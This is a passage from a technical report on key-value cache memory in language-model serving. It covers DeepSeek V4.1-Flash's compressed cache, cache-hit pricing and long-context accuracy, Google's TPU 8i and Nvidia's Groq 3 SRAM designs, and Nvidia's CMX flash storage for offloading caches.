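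*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that this split doesn't save cache memory by itself, because each layer in the second half could still have its own keys and values. The saving comes from making those layers share one set.

V4.1-Flash also limits how much of the cache it reads. Layer 20 scores every earlier position and keeps only the 16,384 highest-scoring ones as candidates for later selections. When the context window is full, generating one token requires reading about 190 MB, or a fifth of the stored cache, and nearly all of that is index keys. DeepSeek reports that the arithmetic per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to one million.

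### How much memory a server needs in practice

The 890 bytes per token cover only the part of the cache that grows with the text. HelixML's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) notes that the figure leaves out the sliding windows, the allocator's overhead and any duplicate copies the software makes. The windows take about 2.6 MB per request, about the same as 3,000 tokens of long-range cache, so in a short chat they use more memory than the long-range cache does.

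Serving software may also use a less compact format. vLLM's guide *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that a server with four Nvidia H200s has 38.5 GiB per GPU left for caches, enough for about 20 million tokens. If each GPU holds a full copy of the cache, as is usual with latent designs, each token takes about 2,070 bytes, 2.3 times DeepSeek's figure. The server could then hold 19 requests at the full window, compared with 44 at DeepSeek's figure. Even at this size, a million tokens take only 2.2 GB.

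The model's weights now take more memory than its cache. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and another 196 billion in lookup tables that store learned patterns of two to four tokens. Together they take 511 GB, as much as the long-range caches of about 550 full-window requests. vLLM advises operators that weights and batch size, not the cache, limit capacity for this model. The lookup tables can be stored in ordinary DRAM because the server needs only a few rows for each token.

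DeepSeek has used part of the saving to keep more text. V3.2 drops its earlier reasoning at each new user message, but V4 keeps all of it throughout a conversation that involves tools. DeepSeek attributes this change to the longer context window. An agent no longer has to work out its plan again after each message, but its context grows faster.

Users can also make V4.1-Flash reason for longer by raising its effort setting, which ranges from 1 to 100. Raising it from 25 to 100 produces about 2.5 times as many output tokens and lifts the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. Settings between 60 and 80 give most of the improvement for less than half the tokens of the maximum. The increase in tokens is smaller than the fourfold cut in bytes per token, so a request at the highest setting still needs less cache than the same task did on V4-Flash at a low setting, unless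 V4-Flash solved it with far fewer tokens.

### The cache in HBM and the cache on flash

DeepSeek (2026) reports in its launch announcement that V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the flash storage that V4-Flash needs. The difference comes from the sliding windows.

A server that resumes a conversation needs the long-range entries for the whole text and the window entries for the last 128 tokens. Saving window entries for every token would take about eight times as much space as the long-range entries, so V4's servers saved a snapshot of the window only at the end of each prompt and each reply. Each snapshot takes about 3 MB in V4-Flash, as much as the long-range entries for 900 tokens. Agents often add only a few hundred tokens per step, so snapshots made up nearly half of the saved data.

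DeepSeek found that servers reuse these snapshots only within minutes, during an active session, but may need the long-range entries much later. For V4.1-Flash, it moved the snapshots to a pool that takes up 10% of each server's DRAM, and servers delete them after a few minutes. The long-range entries stay on flash or in DRAM for at least 72 hours. Removing the snapshots halves the data in long-term storage, and the smaller entries cut the remainder to a quarter, leaving an eighth of the original amount.

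If a user returns after the snapshot is gone, the server has to rebuild it. To rebuild it exactly, the server would have to recompute 128 tokens for every layer, or 5,120 tokens in a 40-layer model, because each layer's window depends on the window of the layer below. DeepSeek's servers process only the last 128 tokens, which produces an approximate copy. The model's later output can therefore depend slightly on where in the text the server resumed.

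### What happened to cache-hit prices

DeepSeek charges less for input tokens whose cache it already holds. In late 2025, it charged 2.8 cents per million tokens for these cache hits on V3.2 and 28 cents for other input. At those prices, a typical coding run in vLLM's Codex data, with 1.5 million input tokens and a 94.2% hit rate, would cost about 4 cents for hits and 2.5 cents for misses. Hits would make up most of the input bill despite the discount because the agent sends so many of them.

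The launch announcement makes the same point about agents. DeepSeek lowered its prices when it released V4.1-Flash on September 10, 2026, and it charges half the peak rate at off-peak times. From September 14, it sent requests for the more expensive V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash and billed them at V4.1-Flash's rate.

A smaller cache makes such cuts affordable. A history of 120,000 tokens, about the median in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, takes about 6 GB at V3.2's 50,000 bytes per token. Storing it for 72 hours costs about 0.15 cents, assuming flash that costs nine cents per gigabyte and lasts three years. DeepSeek charged 0.34 cents for one cache hit covering the whole history. At 890 bytes per token, the storage cost falls to about 0.003 cents. These figures exclude the cost of servers, networks and the HBM that the request occupies while it runs.

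The smaller cache is not the only reason for the lower prices. The same model also nearly halves the computation in prefill, which reduces the cost of cache misses, and DeepSeek doesn't say how much each change contributed. Prices also depend on competition and the margin the company chooses.

### What compression does to accuracy

Every step in this series discards some information. Pooling blends several tokens into one entry, an indexer can fail to select the relevant passage, and 4-bit storage rounds the numbers. A model may still do well on short problems, so the best tests have answers that depend on details scattered through a very long text.

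DeepSeek tested V4 and the competing models on two such benchmarks at one million tokens. MRCR places several nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. CorpusQA asks questions about a large collection of documents.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, without reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| V4-Flash, maximum reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
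| V4-Pro, without reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |

V4-Pro beat Google's model on both tests and trailed Anthropic's by about ten points. V4 can use a million-token window, but DeepSeek says its retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that.

Reasoning roughly doubles the MRCR scores. Part of V4's long-context ability therefore depends on generating more tokens, which lengthens the cache again, though only slightly at this scale. The results don't show how much the pooling itself reduces accuracy, because that would require a comparison with a version of V4 that had the same training but an uncompressed cache.

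For V4.1-Flash, the report compares base models, before the final training stages, on LongBench-V2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts on which random guessing scores 25%. V3.2 scored 40.2%, V4-Flash 44.7% and V4.1-Flash 45.2%, so scores didn't fall as the cache shrank from about 50,000 bytes per token to 890. V4.1-Flash was still six points behind V4-Pro, which scored 51.5%, although DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as fully on par with its predecessors and it does match them on many benchmarks. V4-Pro's greater size could explain the gap, since it also leads by 13 points on a test of factual knowledge.

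DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage marginal and the loss from approximate windows negligible, but gives no scores for either comparison. It also says that selection errors and approximate windows could cause failures in cases it hasn't tested. HelixML, which had inspected the model but not yet run it, recommends giving the model the same long tasks with no stored cache, with a complete one, and with only the long-range part, then comparing the answers.

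Independent evaluations of these models measure general ability more than retrieval. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a July 2026 version of V4-Flash overtook V4-Pro on independent tests after further training, with no change to its architecture. In October, DeepSeek released new weights for V4.1-Flash that use the same cache design. DeepSeek reports that they raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, from 31.2% to 42.3% and shortened the outputs. Training can evidently change a model's scores by more than cache compression usually does, so a small loss from compression is hard to detect by comparing one generation with the next.

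### Whether other developers have done the same

The next table gives the long-range cache sizes of some other open-weight models, calculated from their published dimensions. All figures assume 16-bit numbers, so the caches of the two DeepSeek models appear larger than they are in use.

| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Bytes per token at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | all 62, grouped-query | 253,952 |
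| Qwen3-235B | all 94, grouped-query | 192,512 |
| Kimi K2 | all 61, latent | 70,272 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 of 36, grouped-query | 36,864 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15 of 60, grouped-query | 30,720 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | all 61, pooled | 9,848 |
| Kimi Linear | 7 of 27, latent | 8,064 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 of 40, pooled and shared | 3,200 |

DeepSeek's caches are at the low end for size, but other developers are shrinking theirs too. Moonshot AI adopted latent attention for Kimi K2, which has the same cache per token as DeepSeek-V3. Its smaller experimental model, Kimi Linear, uses a hybrid design in which only seven layers keep an entry for each token, bringing its cache per token below V4-Pro's. Alibaba made a similar change between Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, which cut the cache per token by a factor of six. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, half of the layers attend only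 to the latest 128 tokens.

MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, from fixed-size memory in most layers of its M1 model to full attention in every layer of M2. It explained that more efficient designs had seemed as good as full attention on standard benchmarks but proved weaker at complex, multi-step reasoning in larger models. M2.5 kept full attention and needs about 80 times as many bytes of cache per token as V4.1-Flash at the same precision. An operator's memory needs therefore depend heavily on which open model it runs, even among models released in the same year.

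Nobody outside the company can do this calculation for a closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish context windows and prices, often with a discount for cached input, but not the number of layers, the width of the cached vectors or the number format for their leading models. A low cache-hit price could reflect a small cache, cheap storage or a thin margin. Claude Opus 4.6's lead on the retrieval tests might come from a larger cache or better training, but Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to tell which.

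## Google's TPU 8i and Nvidia's Groq 3: keeping more data on the chip

Google's TPU 8i, announced in April 2026, is an accelerator for inference, the work of running a finished model. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized the chip's SRAM for the key-value caches of reasoning models in large-scale use, but doesn't give the size of those caches.

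The next table compares the TPU 8i with its predecessor, Ironwood, and with the TPU 8t, a training chip of the same generation. Most of the figures for the new chips come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), and most of those for Ironwood come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
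| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Peak operations per second | 4,600 trillion (8-bit) | 12,600 trillion (4-bit) | 10,100 trillion (4-bit) |

The TPU 8i has 20% less arithmetic speed than the training chip but 32% more HBM bandwidth, which suits decode. It also has 50% more HBM than Ironwood, so the extra SRAM hasn't reduced the amount of HBM Google buys per chip. Bandwidth is only 17% higher than Ironwood's, so reading the full HBM once takes 33 milliseconds, compared with 26 on Ironwood. An operator who fills the larger memory therefore gets slower decode steps.

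### What 384 MB can hold

Llama 3 70B's cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, so 384 MB of SRAM holds about 1,170 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache takes 890 bytes per token, so the same memory holds about 431,000 tokens. A 32,000-token request would fill the SRAM of 27 chips with Llama, while a single chip could hold 12 such requests with DeepSeek, including their sliding windows. Google's statement is therefore plausible if its own models have very compact caches, but not if they resemble Llama 3.

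A pod, the largest group of TPU 8i chips with direct links, has 1,152 chips and 442 GB of SRAM. That is enough to hold the cache for 1.35 million tokens of Llama 3 70B, or ten requests at the model's maximum length. At 890 bytes per token, it could hold 497 million tokens. Gupta and Mugazambi add that at most 1,024 of the chips are active, which lowers the total to 393 GB. Those 1,024 chips also have 295 TB of HBM, 750 times as much, so a busy service will still keep most of its cache in HBM.

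Key-value caches can't fill all the SRAM either. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes the SRAM as a software-managed scratchpad that weights and intermediate results pass through as they move between HBM and the arithmetic units. Keeping the weights there permanently would take far more space. Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of weights would fill the SRAM of 365 chips, and V4.1-Flash's 511 GB wouldn't fit in the combined SRAM of a pod.

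### How much time the SRAM saves

Reading 384 MB from the TPU 8i's HBM takes 45 microseconds. StorageReview says on-chip SRAM has roughly ten times the bandwidth of HBM, so reading the same data from SRAM would take about 4.5 microseconds. A step that reads the chip's entire HBM takes 33 milliseconds, so saving 40 microseconds speeds it up by about 0.1%.

The saving matters only when each chip has little to read. Suppose 64 chips share Llama 3 70B with 4-bit weights, and caches totaling 75,000 tokens fill all their SRAM. Each chip reads 0.55 GB of weights from HBM in 64 microseconds. The step would take 108 microseconds if the chips also read the caches from HBM, but takes 68 if the caches are in SRAM. Using SRAM makes memory reading 1.6 times as fast, but the chips could hold 56 million tokens in total if the operator used their HBM for caches too. SRAM therefore helps an operator who wants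 very fast replies for a few users much more than one who wants to serve as many users as possible.

Sparse attention makes better use of a small, fast memory. The index keys that V4.1-Flash reads for every token take up less than 190 MB even at its full context window, so they would fit in one TPU 8i's SRAM while the rest of the cache stayed in HBM. Google hasn't disclosed whether Gemini works this way.

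### Dividing a cache among chips

A chip can use its own SRAM at full speed, but it can reach another chip's SRAM only over the links between them. The TPU 8i's links carry 1,200 GB per second in each direction, about a seventh of its HBM bandwidth, so fetching cache entries from other chips would be slower than reading them from local HBM. For a pod to benefit from its combined SRAM, each chip has to process the part of the cache it holds and send only the result.

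The chips can divide the cache by layer, by key-value head or by token. If they divide it by token, each chip runs attention over its own tokens only. If chip *i*'s weighted sum of values is *o*ᵢ, and its weights add up to *s*ᵢ, the attention result for the whole text is

**output = (*o*₁ + *o*₂ + …) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)**

In Llama 3 70B, each chip's sums for the 64 query heads contain 8,192 numbers per layer. At 16 bits each, the chip sends a 16 KB message, whether it holds the cache for 100 tokens or 100,000. Longer contexts may still spread the cache over more chips, all of which have to exchange results before the model can continue.

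### Why delay matters more than volume

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately and contains most of the model's weights. When chips share a model like Llama 3 70B, they usually combine their results after each part, which makes 160 exchanges per token across the model's 80 layers. After the last layer, the chips also have to pass on the token that the system picked. Each exchange has to finish before the next computation can start, so the delays add up.

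Nvidia describes the time for each transfer as a fixed delay plus the time needed to move the data, which depends on the message's size. During the fixed delay, the hardware chooses a link, synchronizes the sender and receiver, and resolves conflicts with other messages. At 1,200 GB per second, moving a 16 KB message takes at least 0.014 microseconds. With 256 requests in the batch, the message grows to 4.2 MB and takes 3.5 microseconds. Fast replies require small batches, for which the fixed delay can exceed the time needed to move the data and cancel out the time saved by dividing the work.

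Part of the fixed delay arises because a message may have to pass through several chips. Ironwood and the TPU 8t use a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip connects to six neighbors and the edges wrap around. In an 8 × 8 × 16 grid of 1,024 chips, the farthest chip is half of each dimension away, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

For the TPU 8i, Google replaced the torus with a network called Boardfly, in which no chip is more than seven hops from any other. Four chips form a ring on one board. Copper cables connect each of eight boards directly to the other seven, forming a group of 32 chips, and optical switches link 36 groups into a pod. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* traces the design to Dragonfly, a network that Kim and Dally proposed in 2008. Google reports up to 50% lower delay for workloads with heavy communication. According to StorageReview, Boardfly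 provides less bandwidth than the torus when chips pass data around a ring, which is common in training, so the TPU 8t keeps the torus.

Google also moved the work of combining results to a separate circuit, the collectives acceleration engine. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that this circuit is beside the network connections at the edge of the chip, where it can add up incoming results without first sending them to the main processors or writing them to HBM. Google claims this reduces on-chip delay for these operations by up to a factor of five. Nvidia has long had similar hardware, but XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* suggests that few of its customers use it and that Google's internal teams are better placed to benefit.

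### Traffic that a smaller cache wouldn't remove

Much of the traffic on these links comes from mixture-of-experts layers rather than the cache. These layers, which most of the largest models now use, divide the feed-forward part into many separate networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts are spread over many chips, so at each such layer the system has to send a token's vector to its chosen experts and then collect their results. The choice depends on the token, so almost any chip may need to exchange data with any other.

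DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so each token requires 116 of these exchanges. Assuming each hop takes 0.1 microseconds and every exchange crosses the whole pod, the hops alone would add 186 microseconds per token in the torus and 81 in Boardfly. A target of 1,000 tokens per second allows a total of 1,000 microseconds per token.

Dividing a cache usually involves fewer chips. The 64 chips in the earlier Llama example could form a 4 × 4 × 4 torus with no two chips more than six hops apart, so Boardfly would help little. Google's explanation of Boardfly also focuses on mixture-of-experts models, and Vahdat cites those models as the reason for doubling the link speed. If Google's models cached a tenth as many bytes per token, the cache would need less SRAM, but the experts would still need the fast network.

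### Groq 3, a processor without HBM

Nvidia's Groq 3 has more SRAM per chip than the TPU 8i and no HBM. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), it comes from the startup Groq, and Nvidia buys Groq's chips and has hired most of the startup's engineers. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 24 that the system was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it.

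Each Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150,000 GB per second, 19 times that of a B200's HBM. Groq's earlier chip had 230 MB, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, so even medium-sized models needed many chips. A Groq 3 rack has 256 chips with 128 GB of SRAM in total, which is too little to hold Llama 3 70B's 16-bit weights. Using 8-bit weights would leave 58 GB, enough for about 177,000 tokens of 16-bit cache. Each tray of eight chips can also have up to 384 GB of ordinary DRAM, which is much slower.

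Groq 3 reduces communication delay by planning every transfer in advance. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chips, sets the clock cycles in which each piece of data leaves one chip and arrives at another, so the chips don't have to request data, confirm that it is ready or compete for a link. They also send results in 320-byte pieces as soon as each is complete, so communication overlaps with the rest of the calculation.

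Operators can combine Groq 3 racks with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, in three ways, each of which keeps the cache in a different place.

| Arrangement | Work on Rubin GPUs | Work on Groq 3 | Location of the cache | Data sent between racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode | prefill | all of decode | Groq 3 during decode | the cache, once per turn |
| Split decode | prefill and attention | feed-forward part and experts | Rubin GPUs | one vector per token each way, at each full-attention layer |
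| Draft model | the main model | a small model that proposes tokens | each rack keeps its own model's cache | proposed tokens and corrections |

Split decode is Nvidia's main proposal for very large models. Nvidia describes the following loop:

1. For one layer, the Rubin GPUs update the cache in their HBM and compute attention over the whole context.
2. They send the resulting vector to the Groq 3 rack. A programmable chip passes it from the GPUs, which have no fixed timetable, to the Groq processors, which follow one.
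3. The Groq 3 chips run the layer's feed-forward part or its experts with weights already in their SRAM.
4. The result returns to the GPUs, which start on the next layer's attention.

In this arrangement, a longer context takes up more HBM on the GPUs but no more SRAM on Groq 3, according to Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure*. But the vectors have to cross between racks very quickly. Nvidia aims for 400 tokens per second per user, or 2.5 milliseconds per token. If a model has 80 layers with full attention, each layer has 31 microseconds for attention, the feed-forward part and both crossings. Nvidia divides the requests into small batches so that the GPUs can work on one while Groq 3 works on another.

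### Whether to put weights or caches in SRAM

Google presents the TPU 8i's SRAM as a place for the cache, while Nvidia mostly uses the SRAM in Groq 3 for weights. If a model uses all its weights and reads its whole cache at each step, storing a byte of either in SRAM gives the same gain in speed, because it saves one read of that byte from HBM per step. But weights have a fixed size, and the compiler can assign each one to a chip in advance. Caches grow unpredictably, so an operator who puts them in SRAM has to limit the number of users, limit the context length or move some of the cache elsewhere when space runs out.

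Nvidia's choice requires many chips. A model with two trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 2 TB, which would fill the SRAM of 4,000 Groq 3 chips in about 16 racks. Seven TPU 8i chips could hold the model in their HBM but would take far longer to read it. Moving the weights to Groq 3 leaves more of the GPUs' HBM and bandwidth for caches, so an operator could serve the same users with fewer GPUs. Groq 3 can therefore lower demand for HBM, but the demand from caches remains.

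### Vendors' claims and independent tests

The testing company Artificial Analysis measured Groq 3 running Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. The system produced a median of 3,382 tokens per second with 10,000 tokens of input and 3,431 with about 100,000, so the longer context didn't slow it down. Nvidia attributes this to the fixed timetable and the division of work among many chips.

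The rack's bandwidth is consistent with that result. Its chips can read a combined 40 million GB per second, so reading all 128 GB of SRAM takes 3.2 microseconds if they all read at once. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds. Reading even a large cache from SRAM takes up a tiny part of that time, and most of the rest must be arithmetic, communication and waiting.

Nvidia hosted the test system in its own data centers, so paying customers may get different speeds. ServeTheHome reports that the result was four times as fast as the nearest public competitor, which appeared to be a Cerebras system. It also reports a total of 11,000 tokens per second for one rack running Gemma 4. If that figure applies to the same setup, a rack with 256 chips serves only about three users at full speed. The model is small enough to fit in one rack with its caches, so the test doesn't measure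 split decode on a very large model.

For that case, Nvidia claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its older GB200 NVL72 system, with a two-trillion-parameter model, 400,000 tokens of input and 400 tokens per second per user. That figure includes the gain from replacing the older GPUs with Rubin. Nvidia separates the two effects in its revenue estimates, which are up to five times as much revenue per megawatt with Rubin alone and up to ten times with Groq 3 added. Its performance curves also show that total output per watt falls as more work moves to Groq 3, so GPUs alone are still more efficient when users can accept slower responses.

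Google claims up to 80% better performance per dollar for the TPU 8i than for Ironwood, particularly for fast replies from large mixture-of-experts models, which would let an operator serve nearly twice as many users for the same money. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, an independent source, puts Ironwood's cost at $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 for Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 for the newer B300, in tests with 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 of output and a speed of 100 tokens per second per user. If Google's 80% held for this workload, the TPU 8i would cost about $0.10 per million tokens, but Google made its claim for a different kind of workload, and the TPU 8i's rental price isn't known.

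### TPU 8i Max and availability

On November 9, 2026, Vahdat announced the TPU 8i Max, a larger version of the TPU 8i for agents with long contexts, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. It puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, which doubles the arithmetic speed, SRAM capacity and HBM bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculates that the package has 768 MB of SRAM and about 17,200 GB per second of HBM bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 22,000 GB per second of HBM bandwidth.

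The 768 MB would hold about 2,340 tokens of Llama 3 70B's cache, or 863,000 tokens at 890 bytes each, but SRAM per unit of arithmetic is unchanged. The main gain is that twice as many chips fit in the same rack space.

The TPU 8i Max hasn't shipped, and Google hasn't given a date or a price. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed both it and the original TPU 8i as "coming soon", although Google had promised to make the TPU 8i generally available by the end of 2026. Google's documentation still described Ironwood as the latest TPU available to customers. Google hasn't stated how much HBM the TPU 8i Max will have. If each of its two chips keeps the TPU 8i's 288 GB, one package will need 576 GB, three times as much as an Ironwood chip.

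## Nvidia's CMX and its alternatives: storing caches outside the accelerator

While a conversation is paused for a user's reply or a tool's result, its cache takes up room in HBM without using the memory's speed. Offloading moves the cache to larger, slower memory or storage and brings it back when the conversation resumes. It keeps every entry, so it doesn't change the model's answers the way eviction can.

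Nvidia sells a rack of flash drives, called CMX, that many GPU servers share to store key-value caches. HBM alone is not keeping up with longer contexts. Nvidia (2026) lists 288 GB per GPU for both Rubin and the older GB300.

### The order in which Dynamo places caches

Dynamo, serving software that Nvidia released in March 2025, tracks where each block of cache is stored and moves blocks between five levels. The access times come from an Nvidia technical description.

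| Level | Memory | Access time | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | HBM | nanoseconds | active requests |
| G2 | the server's DRAM | 10–100 nanoseconds | caches that have just left HBM or are about to return |
| G3 | flash drives in the server or rack | microseconds | caches likely to be reused soon |
| G3.5 | CMX, flash shared by many servers | faster than G4 | long histories and text that several agents share |
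| G4 | general network storage | milliseconds | old conversations and logs |

Bandwidth matters more than access time when software loads a whole cache. At 256 tokens per block, Llama 3 70B's 42 GB cache for 128,000 tokens has 500 blocks. A delay of one millisecond per block would add half a second if the software fetched the blocks one after another, but very little if it requested many at once.

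### One conversation on its way down and back

Suppose one B200 with 192 GB of HBM runs Llama 3 70B. The weights leave 52 GB free, enough for one conversation of 128,000 tokens. The GPU connects to the rest of the server over PCIe Gen5, a standard link that carries 63 GB per second in each direction, according to Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*. With Nvidia's order of levels, an idle conversation could move like this:

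1. The model finishes its reply and the user starts reading. The cache stays in HBM as long as no other request needs the space.
2. A second user sends a long document. Dynamo copies the first user's cache to the server's DRAM, which takes 0.67 seconds, and frees the HBM.
3. More conversations pause. A terabyte of DRAM holds only 23 caches of this size, so the software moves the older ones to flash drives in the same server.
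4. When the local drives fill up too, the cache moves to CMX, where other servers can also reach it.
5. The user returns. Dynamo finds the cache, chooses a server and starts loading the blocks before decode begins. A CMX connection can deliver 42 GB in 0.42 seconds at its rated speed, but the GPU's PCIe link still needs 0.67 seconds. If the two transfers overlap, the cache is back in HBM after about 0.7 seconds.
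6. The GPU runs prefill on the new message and starts decoding.

If the user stays away for days, the software can move the cache to general network storage or delete it. Loading the cache, even from shared flash, is much faster than recomputing it, which would take eight H100s about 10 seconds.

Moving a cache out of the GPU is harder to do during short pauses. Half of the tool calls in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions finished within 0.3 seconds, but moving a 42 GB cache out and back over PCIe takes 1.3 seconds. Nvidia's Vera processor has a faster connection to Rubin GPUs, rated at 1,800 GB per second, which could move the same cache in as little as 23 milliseconds. Nvidia recommends keeping caches in Vera's memory during tool calls.

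Vera supports up to 1.5 TB of memory, enough for 35 such caches. However, TrendForce reports that Nvidia has decided to halve the memory on its Vera Rubin modules because suppliers can't provide enough. That would leave room for 17 caches.

### How CMX works

Nvidia (2026) announced the system on January 5 as the Inference Context Memory Storage Platform, and by March 16 the company was calling it CMX. It serves a pod, which here means several racks of GPUs that share a network and storage.

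CMX's main component is BlueField-4, a chip that handles network and storage work in place of a server's main processor. It combines general-purpose processor cores, a network adapter and circuits for encryption and error checking. Nvidia puts BlueField-4 chips in the storage rack, where they control the flash drives, and in the GPU servers, where they request and receive the data.

CMX uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network hardware writes data straight into another machine's memory. When Dynamo needs a cache, the BlueField-4 in the GPU server requests it over Ethernet. A BlueField-4 in the storage rack reads the flash drives and sends the blocks to the server's DRAM or the GPU's HBM. The main processors do little of this work, whereas in an ordinary storage server the main processor runs the storage software and may copy data through its own memory before sending it on.

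CMX also leaves out much of what ordinary storage does to protect data, such as keeping several copies and running consistency checks in the background. A cache needs less protection than customer records do, because a server can recompute a lost cache from the text.

A rack has 16 trays with four BlueField-4 chips each and holds about 9,600 TB, according to TrendForce. It could store about 229,000 of the 42 GB caches, while the HBM of eight B200s can fit 33 alongside the weights. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rack could hold the long-range caches of about 10 million conversations of a million tokens each. An operator running that model needs far less shared flash per user, or can keep conversations for much longer.

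The rack can't deliver all those caches at once. Each BlueField-4 has an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection, so 64 of them can send at most 6,400 GB per second, or about 153 of the Llama caches. Reading the whole rack at that rate would take 25 minutes. If the rack were full and the average user returned more often than every 25 minutes, it would run out of bandwidth unless the faster levels handled some of the requests.

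### What Nvidia's fivefold claims compare

Nvidia claims that CMX delivers up to five times as many tokens per second as "traditional storage" and up to five times the power efficiency. The technical description defines this baseline as general-purpose storage systems that run on ordinary x86 processors. The claims therefore don't cover comparisons with caches in DRAM or on local flash, which systems such as Mooncake already use.

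If faster storage only removes waiting and recomputation, a fivefold gain in throughput requires that the GPUs in the slower system spent at least 80% of their time on those two things. If they spent only 20%, throughput could rise by at most 25%.

Nvidia's product overview describes the claimed power efficiency as being "for KV cache operations", so it covers only part of the system. If storage used 5% of a data center's power, making it five times as efficient would save 4% of the total.

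Lower power use is still a good reason to keep idle caches on flash. Ma and Patterson estimate that 42 GB of memory capacity draws about 35 watts in HBM4, 8 watts in DDR5 and half a watt on a flash card. These figures are for memory in use, so they overstate the power needed to hold idle data, but the differences are large.

Cloud companies including CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Oracle planned to use the underlying storage design, as did the French model developer Mistral AI, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA STX & CMX* (2026). Storage vendors expected to offer products in the second half of 2026. NAND Research advised operators to look at performance data from early adopters before buying. No independent test of CMX seems to have appeared by early December.

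Nvidia reports that a Vera Rubin rack delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack at 160 tokens per second per user. The test used AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, including the pauses for tool calls. Nvidia attributes the gain to new GPUs, 4-bit numbers, better use of experts, Dynamo, Vera's memory and CMX together, so the figure doesn't show how much CMX contributed.

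### Why active caches stay in HBM

The system has to load an idle cache back into HBM only once per turn, but a model with full attention has to read its active cache again for every token it generates. Reading 42 GB takes 5.2 milliseconds from a B200's HBM and 0.67 seconds over PCIe Gen5, which is 127 times as long.

If the GPU loads the cache into HBM first, a 1,000-token reply takes about 23 seconds, including 0.67 seconds for loading. If it leaves the cache in the server's DRAM and reads it over PCIe at each step, it produces at most 1.5 tokens per second, so the same reply takes at least 11 minutes. CMX has the same limit because its data travels over the same link to the GPU.

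Keeping only part of the cache outside the accelerator doesn't help much either. At each step, the B200 spends 22.7 milliseconds reading weights and cache from HBM. In that time, PCIe can deliver about 1.4 GB, or 3.4% of the cache. If a tenth of the cache were outside, each step would take 67 milliseconds, almost three times as long, even if both transfers ran at the same time.

Adding GPUs raises both speeds together, so the ratio between them stays the same. Vera's link narrows the gap, but reading 42 GB over it still takes at least 23 milliseconds, more than ten times the 2.2 milliseconds needed to read it from Rubin's HBM. The HBM time assumes the bandwidth of 19,200 GB per second given in Nvidia's November post, which is lower than the 22,000 in other specifications.

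### How far sparse attention relaxes the limit

With sparse attention, the GPU needs only part of the cache for each token. At 131,072 tokens of context and 16-bit precision, DeepSeek-V3.2 reads all 2 GB of its index keys at each step, but only a selected 0.14 GB of its 9.2 GB latent cache.

A server could therefore keep the index keys in HBM and the rest in DRAM. Each request would then need less than a fifth of the HBM, and fetching the selected entries over PCIe would take 2.3 milliseconds per token, which is fast enough for a single user.

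Three things limit the benefit:

- **Batch size:** All the requests on a GPU share its PCIe link. With 32 requests of this length, the selected entries take 73 milliseconds per step, which holds each user below 14 tokens per second.
- **Waiting at each layer:** The GPU learns which entries a layer needs only when that layer's index scores are ready. It can't fetch them all in advance. A delay of 20 microseconds per layer adds 1.2 milliseconds per token, but a delay of one millisecond, typical of general network storage, adds 61.
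- **Read size:** Flash drives read at least about 4 KB at a time, while a latent entry in one layer takes 1,152 bytes. If the selected entries are scattered, the drive may have to read 3.6 times as much data as the model uses.

The batch-size limit is less strict if the server keeps recent tokens' entries in HBM, because many of the selected entries are among them. The server could also keep entries that successive tokens select repeatedly.

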